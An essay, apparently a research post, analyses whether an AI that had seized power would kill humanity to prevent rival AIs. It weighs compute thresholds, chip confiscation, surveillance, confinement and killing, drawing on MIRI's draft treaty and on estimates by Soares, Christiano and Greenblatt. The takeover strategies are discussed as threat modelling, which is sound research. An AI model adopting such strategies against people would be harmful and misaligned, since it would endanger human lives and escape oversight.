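The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a misaligned AI would care about people even slightly. Soares thinks making an AI care even that much is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences, some of which could easily concern the civilisation that made them. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting possible trades with aliens or others who care about humans.

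### When small models catch up

Better methods might let a small AI do almost everything a large one can. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, test this idea for companies. They compare a developer with a fixed budget, whose models they call meek, with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The small developer's effective computing grows by a factor *a* each year and the large one's by a bigger factor *b*. If *P*(*C*) is the performance that computing *C* buys, meek models catch up when

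*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* grows

Small models always catch up if performance has a maximum, such as 100% in an exam. Without a maximum, they catch up only if performance grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is the amount of computing, apart from some unusual cases. Squaring *C* adds only about 0.7 to log(log *C*).

The same pair of models can be converging on one measure and diverging on another. Suppose an AI works in steps and any mistake ruins the whole task. If its chance of a mistake is *ε* per step, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps. The error rates below are invented:

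| | Small model's errors | Large model's errors | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | 0.1% | 90% against 99% | 69 steps against 690 |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% against 99.99% | 690 steps against 69,000 |

Fogelson and colleagues do a similar calculation with METR's data on task length, assuming that the small developer follows the large developer's path at 55% of the speed. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points around the end of 2026 and falls below 0.1 points by 2040. By then the small developer's models can handle tasks of about 5,700 hours, and the large developer's, 46 million hours. Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as illustrations, not forecasts.

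For some kinds of harm, reaching a fixed level is enough. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, and a better engine on a supercomputer makes no difference to the champion's chances. A rival AI might similarly become good enough to defeat any human army. But it would be fighting the incumbent, and the phone still loses to the better engine. In a game without draws, a common model of the chance of winning is

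your strength ÷ (your strength + your opponent's strength)

An incumbent a million times as strong as its rival would lose about one contest in a million, which is ten times the one-in-ten-million threshold from the first example.

This model may be wrong for a conflict between AIs. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the right moves never loses, however clever the opponent. If computer security is like that, a mature incumbent could become immune to intrusion. If some attack has no defence, a rival only has to be capable enough to find it, and small models could eventually become that capable. Fogelson and colleagues leave open which of these is true, and note that attack and defence may depend on different abilities.

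In a summary of the RAND report with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's may close a gap in model capability without closing the gap in infrastructure.

Isolated survivors might not qualify as a meek developer. Fogelson and colleagues' result requires *a* to be greater than 1. A company that can buy better chips and read other people's research easily meets that condition, but *a* is below 1 for survivors whose chips fail faster than their methods improve. Unless these survivors make a breakthrough or find more chips, they fall further behind and never approach the maximum on any test.

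### Before and after the incumbent can do without people

The incumbent would be weakest just after the takeover, while people still ran its mines, power stations and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

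Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work for years without expensive repairs. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Binder's analysis is closer to Cotra's view. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, only about a third of the work in a self-reproducing industrial economy needs movement and skilled hands. Maintenance and repair jobs, among the hardest to automate, make up 18% of that third, or about 6% of the total. Binder thinks making enough robots would take only a few years once an AI knew which ones to build. A superintelligence might find a quicker route. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers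 at first, then run robot factories, and eventually use microscopic machines that might double the amount of physical work in days or weeks.

Soon after a takeover, a rival might not need to be rebuilt. An AI that had seized the largest data centres could still face other companies with models only months behind it and the staff and chips to improve them. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster could decide which AI ends up owning the available resources, even though it barely changes their total in the long run.

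Both sides largely accept that the threat is greatest at this stage. Christiano says a weak AI may find it hard to rule out a threat from people without killing them. Greenblatt also thinks weaker AIs have more reason to kill, but says they might spare some people to keep human allies. Soares suggests in a footnote that the AI would remove people early so that they couldn't build other AIs. He expects this stage to be short because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

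Killing people would also harm the incumbent most in this period, because its own machines would stop without them. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions of workers even if AI made all the important decisions, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. The incumbent could kill AI researchers and spare electricians, but the engineers who keep its chip factories running might also be useful to a rival. Its motive to kill everyone could therefore be strongest just after it becomes self-sufficient, when it no longer needs people but isn't yet much more powerful than they are.

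Even then, it could spend far more on protection than Christiano's trillionth. A thousandth of the output of an economy the size of today's would be about $100 billion a year. If output doubled every year, that sum would be only about a millionth of annual output ten years later.

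## Would controlling chips remove the reason to eliminate humans?

An incumbent AI could try to prevent humans from building a rival by milder means than killing everyone. It could control the chip factories, collect or destroy the chips people already have, monitor people, or take away most of their technology. How far it would have to go depends mainly on the minimum compute needed to build a rival.

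### Holding the factories

Very few companies can make accelerators, so an incumbent could cut off the supply by seizing or wrecking a small number of plants. Barnett, writing about governments, thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than tracking those that companies have already sold.

But people would still have the old chips. If they kept all 40 million H100-equivalents and ran them at half of top speed, they could perform about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, more than a thousand times what it took to train Grok 4. Controlling the factories would therefore not be enough to prevent a rival, unless the rival needed even more computation than that or the incumbent already had most of the chips. It would limit how long people had to build one, because the old chips would wear out within a few decades.

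### Collecting the chips

Nobody has published a plan for an AI to confiscate the world's AI chips, but MIRI has drafted a treaty under which governments would do something similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text and the reasoning behind it. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, partly because a superintelligence might kill everyone to prevent humans from making competing AIs.

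Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To enforce this, governments would bring every cluster of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site, but could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

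The threshold of 16 H100s fits the limits on training. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A group just under the threshold could therefore do small training runs freely, but a banned run would take two years. MIRI calls that unprecedentedly long and thinks somebody might detect it. The threshold also leaves hobbyists unaffected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

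The table shows how easily governments could find sites of different sizes, according to the treaty's commentary. It also shows the most computation that one site just below each size could do in a year, at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

| If the incumbent takes every site with at least | Finding them | A site just below that size could do, in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | easy, from their size and power use | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
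| 10,000 H100s | probably possible for intelligence agencies | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 H100s | unclear | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 H100s | starts to become quite difficult below this size | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 H100s | likely to be a struggle | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

If building a rival AI took more than 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, an incumbent that found every site with 10,000 or more chips would be safe from a one-year project at a single site. The incumbent should allow a wider margin, because a group that kept going for ten years could do about seven times as much computation, even if its chips failed as often as they did in Llama 3's training. Several groups could also work together over the internet.

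The drafters think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. To find smaller ones, they would need sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres. One version of the plan works in stages, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. The commentary notes that a staged plan gives people time to hide chips. An incumbent would face the same problem if it announced its actions, so it would have good reason to strike everywhere at once.

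The incumbent AI's job would be easier than the governments' in some ways. Much of the treaty deals with mistrust, because China and the United States would each have to prove to the other that they had no secret cluster on a military base. The incumbent would have nobody to reassure. It also wouldn't have to spare hobbyists, so it could lower the limit to one gaming card. But smaller clusters are hard to find, which is partly why the treaty sets its limit at 16 H100s, and MIRI admits that even that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

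Destroying chips might take less searching than collecting them. Barnett mentions a RAND report on how governments might fight an AI that had escaped onto computers around the world. One of its extreme options is to set off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, which could disable electronics over a wide area. This might not work, because some data centres are shielded and a few H100s in a metal box in a cellar might well survive. An incumbent that tried it would also have to protect its own machines.

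### Nobody knows the safe level

The draft treaty's limits are far below what leading developers now use. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would ban another run like it. A training run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars.

Even so, MIRI can't be sure that the limit is low enough. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error falls as a training run grows if methods and data stay the same, but they can't predict which dangerous abilities appear at a given error. The post explaining the limits says that the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little with the methods known when the treaty starts.

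The treaty would also be unsafe if illegal research made it possible to build a rival AI in a run below 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would probably let monitored runs use only methods from before the treaty, but nobody would check the methods used in smaller runs.

One reader of the post thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 running at top speed could do that much computation in 28 hours. The reader concludes that governments couldn't enforce a limit that low and should plan so that they don't have to. If this is right, an incumbent AI would have to confiscate home computers, as well as every data centre and server on Earth, to be safe.

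MIRI argues that uncertainty is a reason for strict limits, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake hard. The same reasoning is less reassuring when an incumbent AI that doesn't care about people applies it. If the AI isn't sure how little hardware humans would need to build a rival, the cautious course is to take more chips than it probably needs to, or to go beyond controlling chips. But it would probably know more about that minimum than any human does, so the outcome would depend more on what the minimum actually is.

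### How chip control wears out

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. If efficiency tripled annually, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 within about four years to keep blocking the same AI. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 60 a year, they would have just over a year. He therefore thinks governments would need to restrict research as well as chips to hold AI back for more than a few months.

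He also sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could undo them. They could recover from a trick that fools their chip monitors. Tracking down hardware that has already spread would be difficult, and taking back a published discovery or a released model would be almost impossible. Nobody can identify the moment when control is lost, because nobody knows how many chips outside government control are too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do.

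An incumbent that had shut down the AI industry would be in a much better position than those governments. Fifty isolated researchers improving their methods by 5% a year would need 94 years to cut the requirement a hundredfold, and their chips would fail long before then. The main remaining danger would be a breakthrough, or a discovery published shortly before the takeover.

A group within the limit of 16 H100s could still run a released model as large as Kimi K2.5. The treaty would allow this, since its drafters don't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous. Barnett thinks that if a later open model could do AI research without people, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective, and governments would have to control even small clusters. An incumbent that couldn't find every cluster would have to watch people instead.

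### Watching people

Surveillance can reveal a project that a search for chips has missed. Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the best methods, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. An incumbent could start by watching the same people, but it would miss a self-taught group with a stored model.

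How closely the incumbent would have to watch depends again on the compute floor. One gaming card needs eight years to perform 10^22 FLOP, so yearly visits would give the incumbent several chances to notice. The same card needs only 29 days to perform 10^20 FLOP, so yearly visits would be almost useless and the incumbent would need something close to constant surveillance of everyone with a computer.

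Soares and his critics disagree about whether controlling chips would be worth the trouble for an AI. Soares thinks killing people would be easier, because they would otherwise keep trying to defeat any monitoring system. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

AI researcher Carl Shulman disputes this in the comments, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. The guards would use little energy compared with people's bodies, let alone compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also look after the people and run the local machinery. Since the AI's society would already be full of secure robots and software, guarding people would take only a few more copies.

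A human body uses about 100 watts. An H100, which on Carlsmith's central estimate could run one human-level mind, uses 1,600 watts including its share of the server and cooling. With today's chips, an AI guard would need 16 times as much power as the person it guarded. If the guards' hardware were as efficient as a brain, which uses 20 watts, five guards would use as much power as one person. Shulman is presumably imagining technology at least that efficient.

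The number of chips is a bigger obstacle at the start. The whole stock of autumn 2026 could run

40 million guards ÷ 8 billion people = one guard for every 200 people

and the incumbent would have no chips left for anything else. If its stock doubled every year, it could run one guard per person after about eight years, still using every chip, and after 18 years the guards would take up only a thousandth of the stock. Once it had enclosed the sun, a trillionth of the sun's output would come to about 50 kilowatts for each person, enough for some 30 guards even at the H100's efficiency.

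So Shulman seems right about a mature incumbent, while Soares has a stronger case in the first years. Even then, the incumbent wouldn't need to guard everyone equally, because most people couldn't train an AI even with a data centre. If one person in 10,000 could make a serious contribution, guarding those 800,000 people individually would take 2% of the chips. Cameras and simpler software could monitor many of the others.

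Killing people has these problems too. It would stop an engineer who lives openly and has a server hidden in the cellar, but not a group whose existence the incumbent hasn't discovered, unless the incumbent used something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered disease, or made the whole planet uninhabitable. An incumbent that relied on finding people one at a time would need much the same search to kill everyone as to monitor them, although it could stop searching once it was sure that nobody was left.

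### Taking away technology

An incumbent could also leave people alive without electricity or computers. This would work almost regardless of how little computation a rival AI needs. If all eight billion people did one operation per second by hand without ever sleeping, they would need 400 years to perform 10^20 FLOP. To compute faster, they would have to rebuild a chip industry or find old chips that still worked, and then power them. The incumbent would still have to watch for generators and hidden machines, but it could do much of that from above.

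In the same thread, Soares thinks it unlikely that an AI would confine humanity to the solar system and a low level of technology, and Shulman replies that an AI would need few resources to avoid imposing either restriction. Their exchange is about how generous an AI might be, but it is also relevant to safety. Shulman's guards would control the technology around people, so an AI with enough resources to maintain them wouldn't have to take the technology away.

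Suddenly losing electricity would kill a large share of the world's eight billion people, who can't feed themselves without powered pumps, fertiliser factories and refrigerated transport. The incumbent could prevent those deaths by supplying food itself. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes an AI that boils the oceans and wrecks the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter. A shelter would also make surveillance much easier, since the incumbent would decide what came in, including any accelerators.

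The shelter also weakens Soares's comparison between killing people and monitoring them. He has in mind monitoring a whole civilisation that is free to move about and build things. Keeping the same people in a closed habitat needs far less monitoring, though their lives would be grim.

### When the floor decides, and when it doesn't

If building a rival takes 10^27 FLOP or more, an incumbent AI that controls the chip factories and seizes every site with more than 1,000 chips has very little to fear from any single remaining site. Killing people would then add almost nothing to its security. If a rival takes between about 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, whether chip control is enough depends on how thoroughly the incumbent searches and whether it also stops research. If a rival takes less than about 10^23 FLOP, hidden groups of 16 chips or fewer are enough to build one, so chip control fails and the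 incumbent has to choose between close surveillance, confinement and killing.

At a low floor, an incumbent that compares killing with surveillance will prefer killing when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* + *c*₁ > *c*₂ + *v*

Here *p*₁ is the chance that a damaging rival appears despite surveillance, and *p*₂ is the chance that one appears after an attempt to kill everyone. *L* is the damage a rival would do, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of surveillance and of killing, and *v* is the value the incumbent places on keeping people alive.

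Suppose that soon after the takeover *p*₁ is one in 1,000 and *p*₂ is one in 10,000, that the incumbent would lose a hundredth of everything it will ever own if a rival appeared, and that surveillance and killing use the same resources. The incumbent then does better by killing unless *v* is more than nine millionths of that total. If *p*₁ is only one in a billion, as Christiano thinks it would be for a powerful AI, a *v* of a hundred-billionth of the total is enough to save people. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why a tiny amount of concern might protect people from a mature incumbent and not from a young one. If surveillance uses more resources than killing, *v* has to be larger by the difference.

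An incumbent with no concern for humans has a *v* of zero, so any remaining advantage of killing them, however small, would be enough reason to do it. Soares's conclusion therefore holds for such an AI when the floor is low, provided that killing humans takes fewer resources or is safer than keeping them in a closed habitat. But few people in this dispute are certain that *v* would be zero.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and perhaps a 30% chance that it would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on doing so. The stronger motive would be enough even in the early example. A reader who replied to the notes on Redwood Research's blog put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15%. That reader thinks an AI that picked up some concern for people in training would almost always end up with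 a distorted version of it, and might, for example, simulate crude humans who praise it all day.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares raises a similar worry. He calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as sparing us. If he is right, *v* could be well above zero without helping the people alive at the time.

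### Deaths that chip control wouldn't prevent

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research give an idea of how much the rival-AI motive matters overall. They divide deaths after a takeover into three groups. One is deaths from industrial expansion, which has a 25% chance of killing a large share of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone. Another is deaths caused by an AI that wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it amounts to death. This adds an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction.

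The remaining group covers deaths that help an AI to win power or keep it, including those caused by fear of a rival. Greenblatt's 5% chance that such killing leaves nobody alive applies only if industry hasn't already caused extinction. Since there is an 85% chance that it hasn't,

0.85 × 5% ≈ 4%

so on these figures securing power accounts for about four percentage points of a total extinction risk of roughly 25%. Only part of that comes from fear of a rival, so even if chip control removed the fear completely, the risk of extinction would still be above 20%.

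The effect on the number of deaths could be larger. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average, and killing for power could account for up to 21 of those 50 percentage points. An incumbent that considered itself safe after taking the chips might spare many people it would otherwise kill, but that wouldn't reduce the number it had already killed while gaining power.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort, and the estimates have changed over time. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. A later edit lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%. The estimates still show that someone can take the danger of a takeover very seriously and yet think that securing power is a minor cause of extinction.

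Confiscating chips also wouldn't remove the other reasons Soares gives for expecting an indifferent AI to kill everyone, such as the energy stored in living things. As I recall, Soares estimates that the living things on a square metre hold about ten times the energy an AI could collect in a day from sunlight on the same area. By that estimate, burning the biosphere would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and an AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason not to burn it.
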